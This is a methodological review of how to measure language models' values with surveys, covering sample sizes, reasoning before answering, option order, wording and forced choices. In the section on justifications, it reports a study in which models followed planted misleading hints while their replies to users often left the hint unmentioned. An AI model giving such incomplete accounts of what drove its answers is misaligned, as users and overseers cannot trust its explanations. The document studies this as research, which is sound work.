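Two measurements of the same replies can differ in how noisy they are. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies to each. Random variation between replies accounted for 10.6% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but 33.7% of the variance in how many ideas the models listed.

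*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) found that even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for reliable significance tests with many common metrics. Most of the earlier sampling studies that Libovický listed drew no more than 10.

### Choosing the number from a pilot

A researcher can start with about 30 pilot runs of the whole questionnaire, using the final prompt and sampling settings. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time has only a 4% chance of never appearing in 30 runs. The researcher then calculates the average variance of replies to the same question and the variance of the question averages. The second variance includes some noise from the replies, so the researcher subtracts one-thirtieth of the first variance from it.

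The required number of replies then depends on the result the researcher wants to report:

- For an average score that should generalize to similar questions, *N* = 10 × the reply variance / the question variance brings the standard error to within 5% of the lowest value that repetition can achieve.
- For MSD between averages, *N* is the reply variance divided by the largest acceptable excess.
- For KLD from model to people, *N* = (*K* − 1)/(2 × the largest acceptable excess), where *K* is the number of options the model uses.
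- For the share of one answer to one question, *N* = 0.96/*w*².

Suppose the pilot shows a reply variance of 0.05 and a question variance of 0.06. The average score then needs 9 replies per question. MSD needs 50 for an excess of at most 0.001, and a single share needs 96 for a margin of 10 points. KLD needs 450 for an excess of at most 0.01 on a question where the model uses all ten options. The right number for the same model can therefore range from 9 to 450, depending on the result. A researcher who reports several of these results should use the largest number, or correct the metrics that need more replies than the study can collect.

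A researcher who wants to generalize beyond the survey's topics also needs a pilot with enough groups of questions, and Qiu recommends at least 15. His predictions of the loss of precision were mostly within 16% of the measured value with pilots of that size, but could be off by 38% with six groups. The correlation within groups is also specific to one model and one test, so a pilot with Llama 3 may not predict the correlation for Claude well.

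After collecting the replies, the researcher can check whether there were enough runs by computing the metric on random halves of them. The excess in KLD and MSD caused by a small sample is about twice as large with half the replies, so the average drop from the halves to the full set roughly equals the excess remaining in the full set. If KLD averages 0.57 for halves of 50 runs and is 0.52 for all 100, about 0.05 of the 0.52 is probably due to the small sample. The same check works for the square of self-correlation distance, which has no simple formula for the excess. For total variation and Wasserstein distance, the remaining excess can be up to about 2.4 times the drop.

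## Does reasoning before the answer improve the measurement?

Libovický recommends sampling many replies and having the model justify its answer before it gives a number. His main reasons for the justification are that reasoned answers are closer to ordinary use and that Llama 3's scores settled after fewer samples when it reasoned first. The scores probably settled sooner because the justification gives the answers more structure and reduces random variation.

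The second reason concerns only precision. A score stabilizes after fewer samples when a model's replies vary less. If a prompt made a model answer "2" every time, one sample would be enough, but we would learn no more about the model's values. Taking fewer samples may not save computing either, because each one includes a whole justification.

### Mixed results on survey questions

The table shows how Libovický's results for English prompts and sampled replies changed when the models reasoned before answering. The first three columns compare the models with American respondents. The norm measures how strongly a model's answers correlate with each other, and is 1.66 for Americans.

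| Model | MSD | KLD | Self-correlation distance | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.073 → 0.059 | 2.99 → 1.47 | 1.26 → 1.29 | 0.90 → 1.70 |
| Mistral | 0.041 → 0.022 | 0.77 → 0.26 | 1.17 → 1.62 | 1.77 → 2.80 |
| EuroLLM | 0.059 → 0.125 | 0.72 → 0.97 | 1.56 → 1.74 | 2.55 → 2.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.074 → 0.062 | 1.27 → 1.13 | 2.13 → 1.25 | 3.33 → 1.52 |

Three of the four models moved closer to Americans by both MSD and KLD. EuroLLM moved away, and its MSD of 0.125 is almost twice the largest difference between any two countries in the study. Self-correlation distance got worse for every model except Qwen, though only slightly for Llama 3.

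With reasoning, Llama 3's norm almost matched that of Americans, but its self-correlation distance from them didn't fall. Its answers were therefore linked about as strongly as Americans' answers, but probably not between the same pairs of questions. Mistral's and EuroLLM's answers became even more rigid, perhaps because earlier justifications stayed in the conversation and influenced later answers. Deleting the justifications and keeping only the numbers would test this.

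The effect also depends on the language of the prompt. Reasoning cut Mistral's KLD from Americans by two-thirds in English, but raised it from 0.56 to 0.81 in German and from 0.41 to 0.47 in Czech. EuroLLM's KLD rose in English and German but fell from 1.52 to 1.12 in Czech.

With greedy decoding, reasoning before the answer can make the measurement much worse. Mistral's MSD for English prompts doubled from 0.094 to 0.188, and Qwen's rose from 0.082 to 0.199, while Llama 3 and EuroLLM improved somewhat. A model decoded greedily writes only one justification, which can support an answer that the model would rarely give under sampling. Libovický therefore considers chain-of-thought prompts useful mainly in combination with sampling.

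Other models didn't benefit consistently either. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 predict how 100 WVS respondents had answered 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. They found no significant difference between direct and chain-of-thought prompts. Measured by Wasserstein distance, reasoning brought the models' answers closer to people's in five of the nine combinations of model and topic and further away in the other four.

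One example suggests why reasoning may not help. A man born in the 1970s had agreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The model predicted that he would strongly disagree, and justified this by describing him as valuing education equally for both "despite past societal norms favoring boys". The reasoning seems to have led the model to its usual view instead of the respondent's.

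### Closer to which people?

As with sampling, even a consistent improvement in agreement would not show that reasoning first gives a better measure of a model's values. When Llama 3 answered in English and reasoned first, it moved closer to Americans, but its MSD from Iranians rose from 0.090 to 0.118 and its MSD from Chinese respondents rose from 0.083 to 0.111. Llama 3 and Qwen both moved closer to all four Western countries and further from Iran and China.

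Llama 3's answers agree more with Americans' under chain-of-thought prompts than under direct ones, but less with Iranians'. Reasoning therefore changes which population the model resembles, but the results don't show which of its two sets of answers represents it better. Agreement with people can't settle that question, because the better prompt would then depend on which country's survey a researcher used, and Llama 3's own values can't depend on that choice.

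The same problem affects studies that score models against a fixed set of moral judgments. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 open models on four moral datasets and found that reasoning before the answer raised average accuracy in every model family. Accuracy here means choosing the answer recorded in the dataset, which is a sensible measure of whether a model can reach judgments that the dataset's creators accept. But if a model opposes an action when it answers immediately and supports it after reasoning, both answers are facts about the model, even if only one matches the dataset.

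A better test, which doesn't depend on human answers, is whether reasoned answers are more stable across situations or better predict what the model does in other tasks. Reasoning has no clear advantage in prediction. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), models' responses matched their stated values slightly less well when they reasoned first.

### Is a reasoned answer more realistic?

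Libovický's argument from ordinary use avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on whether the model's answers resemble people's. If users normally receive reasoned answers, those are the answers worth measuring.

However, this is an argument for testing a model the way people use it, which doesn't always involve written reasoning. When it doesn't, the direct answer is the realistic one to test. A company might use a model to sort job applications or remove offensive posts, and ask it only for a label. Some recent commercial models, known as decision models, can't write a justification because they score a fixed list of options in one pass and return no text.

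Chain-of-thought survey prompts are also only somewhat closer to real conversations, because the reply is longer but the question still comes from a survey. Few users ask a model to justify step by step how important family is and then rate it from 1 to 4. They are more likely to ask whether to move away from their parents for a job.

WVS interviewers don't ask people to justify their answers before giving them, so a direct prompt is closer to the procedure that produced the human data. A chain-of-thought prompt may be closer to how people use a chatbot. A researcher who wants to match both needs more than one prompt.

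### How much do the answers move?

Zhang and colleagues found with World Values Survey questions that models' average scores changed for all ten values in Schwartz's system when the models reasoned before answering. Hedonism rose most (+0.056), followed by achievement (+0.047), while power fell slightly (−0.014).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning pushes models towards self-enhancement (success and status) and conservation (order and tradition). This fits the rise in achievement but not the fall in power, which Schwartz also counts as self-enhancement. Still, the reasoning prompt changes all ten averages, so it is not a neutral way to reveal values that were already there.

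A single model can change much more than the average. When Llama 3.2 3B reasoned before answering, Zhang and colleagues measured a shift of 0.366 in universalism and 0.321 in security. On a separate dataset made for safety training, the shifts were only 0.048 and 0.024. The effect of reasoning therefore depends heavily on the questions, and a correction estimated on one questionnaire may not work on another.

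Zhang and colleagues' strongest evidence for reasoning is that it made the models' answers more stable overall. They put each survey question into 625 invented situations, which varied economic pressure, social norms, hierarchy and risk to the community. With reasoning, the models' overall sensitivity to these situations fell 12%, from 1.58 to 1.39 (Zhang and colleagues give 8%, which doesn't match their figures). Sensitivity to the first three factors fell by 10% to 14%, but sensitivity to risk rose by 13%. Reasoned answers are therefore somewhat better for describing what a model expresses across many situations, unless those situations involve risk to the community.

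Models with a built-in reasoning mode allow a cleaner comparison, because the researcher can adjust the reasoning setting without changing the prompt. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five such models 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems and questions about gene editing. Each model judged every scenario three times with little or no reasoning and three times with more. It also named the ethical framework behind its judgment, such as utilitarianism. Madur compared the most common answers in the two modes.

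| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Changed verdicts | Changed frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Even within one mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its three frameworks disagreed on 4 to 22. To separate the effect of reasoning from this noise, Madur would also have needed to compare two independent sets of replies from the same mode.

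However, a two-way verdict can hide a change that a survey scale would show. A model that moves from 6 to 9 on a ten-point scale of justifiability becomes much more permissive, but its verdict stays "permissible". The low rates in the table therefore don't guarantee that reasoning has little effect on survey answers.

The models also did very different amounts of reasoning. Claude used 33 tokens on average, about a sentence or two, and Qwen used 80 times as many. A ranking of models "with reasoning on" therefore partly reflects how much each one reasons under its provider's settings.

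Madur found some signs that reasoning brings models' judgments closer together. Without reasoning, the five models disagreed on 21 scenarios, where an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models gave the same verdict. With reasoning, the average on these scenarios rose to 6.7. But Madur selected them because the models had disagreed, and unusually high disagreement tends to shrink when a measurement is repeated. For the same reason, some of the 79 scenarios on which all five models had agreed were likely to produce disagreement the second time, and four did.

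The results for fairness are more relevant to the quality of the measurement. Madur wrote ten sets of three scenarios, and the scenarios in each set differed only in a detail such as a person's nationality or age. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's verdict changed with that detail in three of the ten sets, and with reasoning in only one. GPT-5.5 and Qwen improved from two sets to one, and the other two models stayed at one. If such details shouldn't matter, these changes are improvements whether or not the verdicts agree with a population's. But with only ten sets, a change in one is weak evidence.

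### What happens when people disagree?

People disagree on many survey questions, so researchers also need to know whether reasoning preserves this disagreement or pushes a model towards one answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using texts that several people had labeled, for example as hate speech or as expressing a positive emotion. They compared ordinary models without reasoning, the same models with chain-of-thought prompts, and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Developers had trained the R1 models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions.

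The main results come from stated distributions. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, across the five datasets and all model sizes. Between a third and half of the annotators disagreed with the majority on the contested texts.

| Texts | Examples in prompt | No reasoning | Chain-of-thought | Long trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 25.4 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| Random | Yes | 26.3 | 24.3 | 23.3 |
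| Contested | No | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.6 |
| Contested | Yes | 24.3 | 23.8 | 26.4 |

Chain-of-thought prompts reduced the average error in all four rows. Models trained to reason at length did best on random texts but worse than chain-of-thought prompting on contested ones, where Ni and colleagues found that these models won only 18% of comparisons. Making them reason even longer rarely helped.

Ni and colleagues also read the reasoning for 40 texts on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, V3, predicted differently. In 85% of cases, R1 concentrated on the labeling instructions, as if everyone would apply them in the same way, whereas V3 considered people's different backgrounds. They suggest that training on problems with one correct answer may have caused R1's focus on the instructions. If so, the type of training matters more than whether a model reasons.

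Cautious estimates also score well on the contested texts. A model that always answered 50% would be wrong by at most 17 points, less than every average error in the table. Chain-of-thought prompts may have helped partly by making the estimates less extreme, not by improving the models' understanding of who disagrees and why.

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models language questions that 100 people had answered, such as whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the probability that each model assigned to each option before and after it reasoned. After reasoning, the probabilities were closer to the distribution of human answers in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset.

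To find the source of this change, they inserted each model's reasoning into the other models. If the reasoning alone determined the result, all models would give the same answer after reading the same text. This was almost exactly true of the top answer. On one dataset, the choice of reasoning text explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, meaning how often a model's top answer matched the most common human answer. But it explained only 8.7% of the variation in how far a model's full distribution of answers was from people's, while the choice of model explained 83.3%.

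Chen and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at ten points. The first 80% of the reasoning explained 38% of the variation in accuracy, and the first 90% explained 65%. Much of its influence therefore came near the end, where a model usually states its conclusion. The probabilities of the other options still depended mainly on the model's prior tendencies, the preferences it has from training regardless of the text it reads.

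These questions were about language, not values, but they suggest why token probabilities after a single justification can't replace sampling many justifications. If the model ends a justification by calling friends "rather important", the probability of "2" will be close to 100%, and the small probabilities of the other answers will reveal little about how often the model reaches other conclusions.

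### Does the justification explain the answer?

Unlike a number, a written justification seems to give the reason for an answer, but it can determine the answer without mentioning everything that led the model there. For example, if a model calls family very important because relatives support each other, a researcher might conclude that it values mutual support, even though factors the text doesn't mention may also have influenced the answer.

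Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, added misleading hints to 498 multiple-choice questions. Some hints attributed a wrong answer to a professor, and others presented it as leaked information. Twelve open-weight models wrote their reasoning first and then a separate reply for the user. In the 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted wrong answer, Young searched both texts for words related to the hint.

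The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, in both the reasoning and the reply in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The share that appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Results also varied by type of hint. Mentions of the professor appeared in both texts in 58.8% of cases, but leaked information was usually missing from the reply.

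The exact percentages depend on a crude method. A model can mention a "source" or a "pattern" without admitting that it followed the hint, or admit it in words that aren't on the list. Some models may also have chosen the wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. But the results clearly show that the explanation a user sees can't be assumed to be a full account of what affected the answer. Young also describes earlier work in which models still reached the correct answer after researchers shortened or corrupted their reasoning, so the reasoning wasn't always necessary.

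Madur's study points to a similar problem with stated principles. In all five models, the named ethical framework changed more often than the verdict, so classifying models by framework would give less stable results than classifying them by verdict. The prompt also placed the explanation after the verdict, so a model that fills in its answers in this order can't use the explanation to reach the verdict.

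Justifications are still worth saving, whether or not they record the real cause of the answer. Users read them, and if an assistant defends a moderate answer with a contemptuous argument, the numerical score won't show the contempt. Justifications also help researchers find replies in which the model misunderstood the question or reversed the scale.

### When a direct answer isn't direct

To compare direct and reasoned answers, researchers need direct answers that contain no reasoning, and these are becoming harder to obtain. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues reported in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (November 2026) that users could no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. Madur had to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro for a similar reason, and even the "instant" setting of Gemini 3 Flash only minimized its reasoning.

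Switching off the reasoning mode may not be enough to prevent reasoning either. Ariel and colleagues asked 29 open-weight models for only the final answer to questions about mathematics and logic. Depending on the test, 32% to 43% of the replies were longer than 16 tokens, and about half to two-thirds of these long replies contained a reasoning step. When the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies to the mathematics questions were still long.

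They compared these requested answers with forced ones, for which they wrote the beginning of the reply themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model they ran with its reasoning mode off, chain-of-thought prompts improved accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 2.7 percentage points over requested answers, but by 16.0 points over forced answers. Most of the requested answers already contained the working, so asking for reasoning added little.

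The same error would make a value evaluation underestimate the effect of reasoning. If *w* is the share of supposedly direct replies that contain reasoning, then:

measured shift ≈ (1 − *w*) × actual shift

For example, if reasoning moves a model's average answer by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 40% of the direct replies contain reasoning, the researcher will measure a shift of only 0.06. The formula assumes that spontaneous reasoning has the same effect as requested reasoning. It worked fairly well for Ariel and colleagues on mathematics but failed on a test of factual questions, where many answers were long simply because they were long names.

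These percentages can't be assumed to apply directly to surveys, because the models wrote long replies more often when problems were hard, and a question about the importance of family doesn't require a calculation. A direct survey answer is usually one digit, so researchers can easily check whether a reply contains anything more. For models with hidden reasoning, they also need the number of reasoning tokens that the provider reports, because the visible reply can be a single digit after thousands of hidden tokens.

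Forced answers are a partial solution because they require an interface that lets the researcher write the start of the reply, and Ariel and colleagues found that doing so could itself change how some models answered. If researchers can neither switch off reasoning nor force the answer, they can use the lowest reasoning setting, but they should describe it as that, not as direct prompting.

Chain-of-thought prompts can fail on newer models too. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes one model that, when asked for step-by-step reasoning, often declined to reveal it and gave essentially the same recommendation as it would have without the request. Comparing the two prompts on such a model would suggest that reasoning has no effect, even though the prompt hadn't changed how the model reasoned.

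### Choosing between the two

Researchers evaluating a system that people already use should keep its normal settings. If a chatbot reasons by default, they should leave reasoning on and not also ask it to think step by step. If a system returns only a label, they should use a direct prompt. They also need direct prompts to read token probabilities and to repeat earlier studies that used such prompts.

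Chain-of-thought prompts are still useful for models without a reasoning mode, as long as users normally see explained answers and the researcher samples many replies. Relying on a single justification generated with greedy decoding is the worst choice.

A researcher who wants to simulate a population can try prompts with and without reasoning on some of the questions, choose the one whose answers agree better with people's, and confirm the choice on the remaining questions. The studies by Yu and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues don't support assuming that reasoning will help.

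A general claim about a model's values should rest on answers given both with and without reasoning, whenever the model allows both. The researcher asks each question the same number of times in each condition and calculates how much the average answer changes. To see how much of the change is due to chance, they can apply the permutation test that Hong and colleagues used for human and model answers. If the average changes by 0.15, but the averages of randomly regrouped replies rarely differ by more than 0.05, reasoning has probably changed the answer.

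Values that appear both in the model's direct answers and in its answers after reasoning have stronger support than those that appear in only one set. Where the two sets differ, the researcher should report them separately, along with the average number of reasoning tokens and the share of direct replies that contained reasoning. An average of the two sets would not describe how the model answers in either condition.

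## How much do wording, option order and answer format change the result?

Asking a model to reason first can change its answers, and so can seemingly trivial details of the prompt, such as whether "very important" comes first or last in the list of options. Collecting more replies to the same prompt doesn't correct for these effects, because they apply to every reply.

Suppose one wording of a question about religion gives an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another wording with the same meaning gives 0.50. With five replies to the first wording, chance could easily produce an average of 0.2 or 0.4. With a thousand replies, the average will be very close to 0.30, but there would be no sign in those replies that the other wording gives 0.50. Messing shows by simulation that the problem gets worse with more questions, because error bars that leave out the effect of the prompt keep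 shrinking around a slightly wrong value and so contain the true value less and less often.

### Reversing the options

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries. They made two changes that shouldn't affect the answer. One reversed the scale, so that 1 stood for "not at all important" instead of "very important". The other asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. They set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs, which leaves little random variation.

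Khan and colleagues used the standard deviation between countries as a benchmark. It was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale. Changes in format often shifted a model's answers by more than that, so a researcher could mistake an effect of the layout for a cultural difference. The exact size of the shifts is less certain, because the paper describes the measure as a plain difference between averages, but its printed formula multiplies each average by its share of the answers before subtracting, which would halve the difference between two equal groups.

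Reversing a numbered scale changes both the position and the number of each option, so this test can't show which one a model follows. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, varied order and labels separately. They asked models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families factual questions and opinion questions, including WVS items, all at temperature zero. They measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produced a model's most common answer to a question.

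| What changed | Opinion questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.328 | 0.485 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.743 | 0.873 |
| Labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.771 | 0.827 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.888 | 0.938 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 |

The figures for option order look too low. A model that answers most factual questions correctly in any order can't have a consistency below 0.5. Kamal and colleagues explain how they translated substituted labels back to the original options, but not whether they did the same for reordered options. If they compared letters rather than content, a model that always chose the same content would look inconsistent. In the other rows, which don't have this problem, presentation matters more than word choice.

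*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that when Rupprecht and colleagues tested models on World Values Survey questions, larger models were generally more robust, but paraphrases and reordered options affected every model.

By contrast, *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in language models, found that reversing the options raised models' scores by only 0.03 on average when they had to choose an option. The scores from the two orders correlated at 0.93. Many individual answers could still have changed, because equal shifts up and down cancel out in the average. Option order can therefore matter a lot for a claim about one question even when it barely affects the overall score.

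### Does the way of reading the answer help?

Shen and colleagues compared how much changes to the prompt affect results from sampled text, token probabilities and perplexity scoring, using 206 World Values Survey (WVS) questions and open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

One study used three styles of prompt: a plain one, one that began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one that first showed an example question, with its answer, about which animal lives in water. Separately, the study reversed the option labels, so that "very important" was D instead of A, and replaced the letters with numbers.

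The effects of wording, option order and answer format were measured in two ways. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the top answer changed. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far the whole answer distribution moved. If a model's split between two options goes from 51/49 to 49/51, the top answer changes but the distance is only about 0.02. If the split goes from 90/10 to 60/40, the top answer stays the same but the distance is 0.30.

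Perplexity scoring was the most stable method on average, and it had the lowest distance for every model when the prompt style changed. Neither sampled text nor token probabilities was consistently more stable than the other, but in the Llama and Qwen families sampled text was more stable when option order and labels changed. Larger models were more stable with all three methods. Models that were sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to order and labels. For sampled text, the two mismatch rates had a correlation of 0.93.

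Perplexity scoring has an advantage in this comparison because it flattens the distribution, which leaves less room for change. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every option an equal share would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Sampled text is at a disadvantage because Shen and colleagues drew only ten replies per prompt. If a model chose between two options 60/40 regardless of wording, two samples of ten replies would still have different majority answers at least 21% of the time.

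### Judging job applicants

Khan and colleagues also looked for effects of format in a practical task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs that expressed opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. It produced 100 pairs for each of the six dimensions in the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's system. The researchers then had the five models rate the letters and varied how they asked for the ratings.

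| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 (power distance) | 0.168 (indulgence) |
| A scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 (masculinity) | 0.088 (indulgence) |
| The model's role | 0.064 (indulgence) | 0.367 (long-term orientation) |
| Asking for reasons | 0.015 (power distance) | 0.770 (long-term orientation) |

The first and last rows show differences between two averages, while the middle rows show standard deviations of three averages, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the number of points on the scale mattered much less than the model's role or whether it was asked for reasons.

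Some of these changes weren't as trivial as Khan and colleagues suggest. The model acted as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant, but only the hiring manager's prompt described an organization "focused on improvement and progress". That description could reasonably lead the model to favor a letter with a long-term outlook. When asked for reasons, the model was instructed to explain itself before rating, but the answer template put the rating first, so we can't be sure that the large shifts came from reasoning before the answer.

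Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions are enough to characterize a country or a model. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the dimensions. With one or two dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. With most of the dimensions, the match rose above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. This held for people's answers as well as for answers from models playing those countries, so it isn't peculiar to models. The rise is partly automatic, because five of the six dimensions already contain most of the information in the full set. The low values are more informative, because they show that resembling a country on individualism doesn't imply resembling it on attitudes to authority.

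Rewording the instruction to role-play a country also made a large difference. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that included example answers and was optimized on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94.

### Letting the model be indifferent

Forcing a choice can create a preference that disappears when the model is allowed not to choose. Mazeika and colleagues required GPT-4o to pick one of two outcomes and reported that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, for every pair of 11 countries and in both orders. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favored some countries over others.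 On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint every time.

This is strong evidence against describing the forced answers as a firm ranking of human lives. GPT-4o may still have a leaning, since even a person with a slight preference might choose the midpoint, and a model may have learned that equality is the acceptable answer. The replication also averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of the trade-offs. Forced choices matter if a system will have to choose between two patients. To support a claim about what the model values, however, the researcher should offer the neutral option and report how often the model takes it.

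Removing the options can change the result even more. In *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models*, Shi, Ju and colleagues (2025) extracted value statements from news in five countries and wrote an opposite for each. When GPT-4 had to choose between a statement from American news and its opposite, it chose the original 91.0% of the time. When it answered the underlying question freely, a second model judged its answer closer to the original statement 50.1% of the time.

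Shi and colleagues consider both methods reliable because the free-text scores were consistent across models and countries. But with two possible verdicts, random judgments would produce a score of 50%. GPT-4's free answers may have been too balanced for the judge to classify, or the choice format may have created most of the agreement. In the format they describe, the original statement was option A, so a preference for A would also have raised the score.

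Researchers disagree about the usual direction of this effect. *GYROval* (2026) reviews three studies with different results. In one, models' forced choices looked nearly random after a correction for option order and labels. In another, cultural differences grew stronger without fixed options. The third found that multiple-choice and open answers were fairly consistent.

### Paraphrase, tone and language

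Models handle simple paraphrases much better. Madur gave five recent models ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. With or without reasoning, every model reached the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs. But ten pairs is a small sample. A model that changed its verdict on a quarter of such pairs would still have about a 6% chance of being consistent on all ten.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B judge 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit. Small edits, such as changing a detail about the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%.

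Changing the instructions had effects of a similar size or larger. Asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation, altered 22.5%. Removing the instructions entirely altered 55.0% of verdicts and reduced the share that blamed only the narrator from 38.2% to 9.2%. Across four reasoning models, such changes altered 19.4% of verdicts.

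These rates aren't fully comparable. For the tests of instructions, van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers of stories from four verdict categories, which gave more weight to ambiguous cases where verdicts change easily. Another model also classified the free answers, and even two human annotators agreed on only 66.1% of a sample that overrepresented difficult answers. Still, the fall in blame is too large to dismiss as noise.

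Tone can also change the result. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten survey questions with 30 different introductions, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, and placed the models on a two-dimensional map of national cultures. A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, comparable to distances between countries, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by at most 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated whether homosexuality is justifiable on a ten-point scale, and its answer differed from the one it gave with the first introduction for 25 of the other 29. Many of these changes must have been small, since the standard deviation was 1.23 points.

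Nguyen and Ahmad summarize the problem with a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (spread between runs + spread between introductions) / spread between models

The ratio exceeded 1 for 42% of model-question pairs. In those cases, one answer can't reliably show how a model differs from the others. The ratio is also high when all the models give nearly the same answer, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean the answer is random.

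Translation also affects the answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), models answered a questionnaire as simulated respondents in Lithuanian and English. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, about five times the variation between runs. The two sets of answers still correlated at 0.889, so language changed the level of the answers more than their pattern.

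The effect of wording may also depend on the type of question. *Knowing But Not Doing* compared five versions of each prompt and found that wording moderately affected models' self-reported values but hardly affected their choices between actions in concrete scenarios.

### What an average over prompts hides

A common remedy is to ask each question in several ways and average the answers. In *ValueCompass*, Shen and colleagues used two versions of each of three parts of the prompt, which gives eight prompts. They averaged the ratings, ignoring missing ones.

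The average depends less on any one phrasing, but it can hide large differences between the answers. On the study's scale from −2 to 2, a model that is neutral (0) on all eight prompts has the same average as one that strongly agrees (2) on four and strongly disagrees (−2) on the other four. If a model refuses six of the eight prompts, the average describes only the two it answered.

One of the three changes altered what the model was asked to rate as well as the wording. In one version it rated a value, and in the other it rated a character who held that value. A model might rate a devout character highly without endorsing devotion, so a difference between the two ratings could reflect a real distinction rather than sensitivity to wording.

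Shen and colleagues report that results varied by less than 5% across ten repeats of the same prompt at a low temperature. Repeating the same prompt doesn't measure how much results differ between prompts, so researchers should publish that spread along with the average.

Averaging over both option orders has a similar drawback. If a model always picks the first option on a four-point scale, its combined answers will be half 1s and half 4s. The average falls in the middle of the scale and the distribution looks like that of a polarized population, although the model chose only by the order of the options.

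### How to divide the calls

For one question, with *V* wordings and *R* replies to each, the variance of the average is:

variance = (wording variance / *V*) + (reply variance / (*V* × *R*))

This is a simplified form of Messing's formula. Wording variance measures how much the averages for different wordings would differ after endless repetition. Suppose it is 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reply variance is 0.05. A budget of 100 calls then gives these standard errors:

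| Wordings | Replies to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.024 |

The second term depends only on the total number of calls, so spreading the same number of calls over more wordings always reduces the standard error. Ten replies, one to each of ten wordings, have a standard error of 0.077, compared with 0.100 for a thousand replies to one wording. A researcher who ignored the variation between wordings would report 0.007 for the thousand replies, about one-fourteenth of the actual standard error.

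One reply per wording is rarely the best plan. Good paraphrases take work to write and check, and with a single reply to each, the researcher can't separate the effect of the wording from chance. *Brittlebench* (2026), which divides variance in a similar way, therefore treats its estimate of prompt effects as an upper limit. With several replies per wording, the researcher can subtract the variance due to chance. For example, if replies to the same wording have a variance of 0.05, and the averages of five wordings with 20 replies each have a variance of 0.0125, chance accounts for 0.05/20 = 0.0025 of the variance between averages and the wording for the remaining 0.01.

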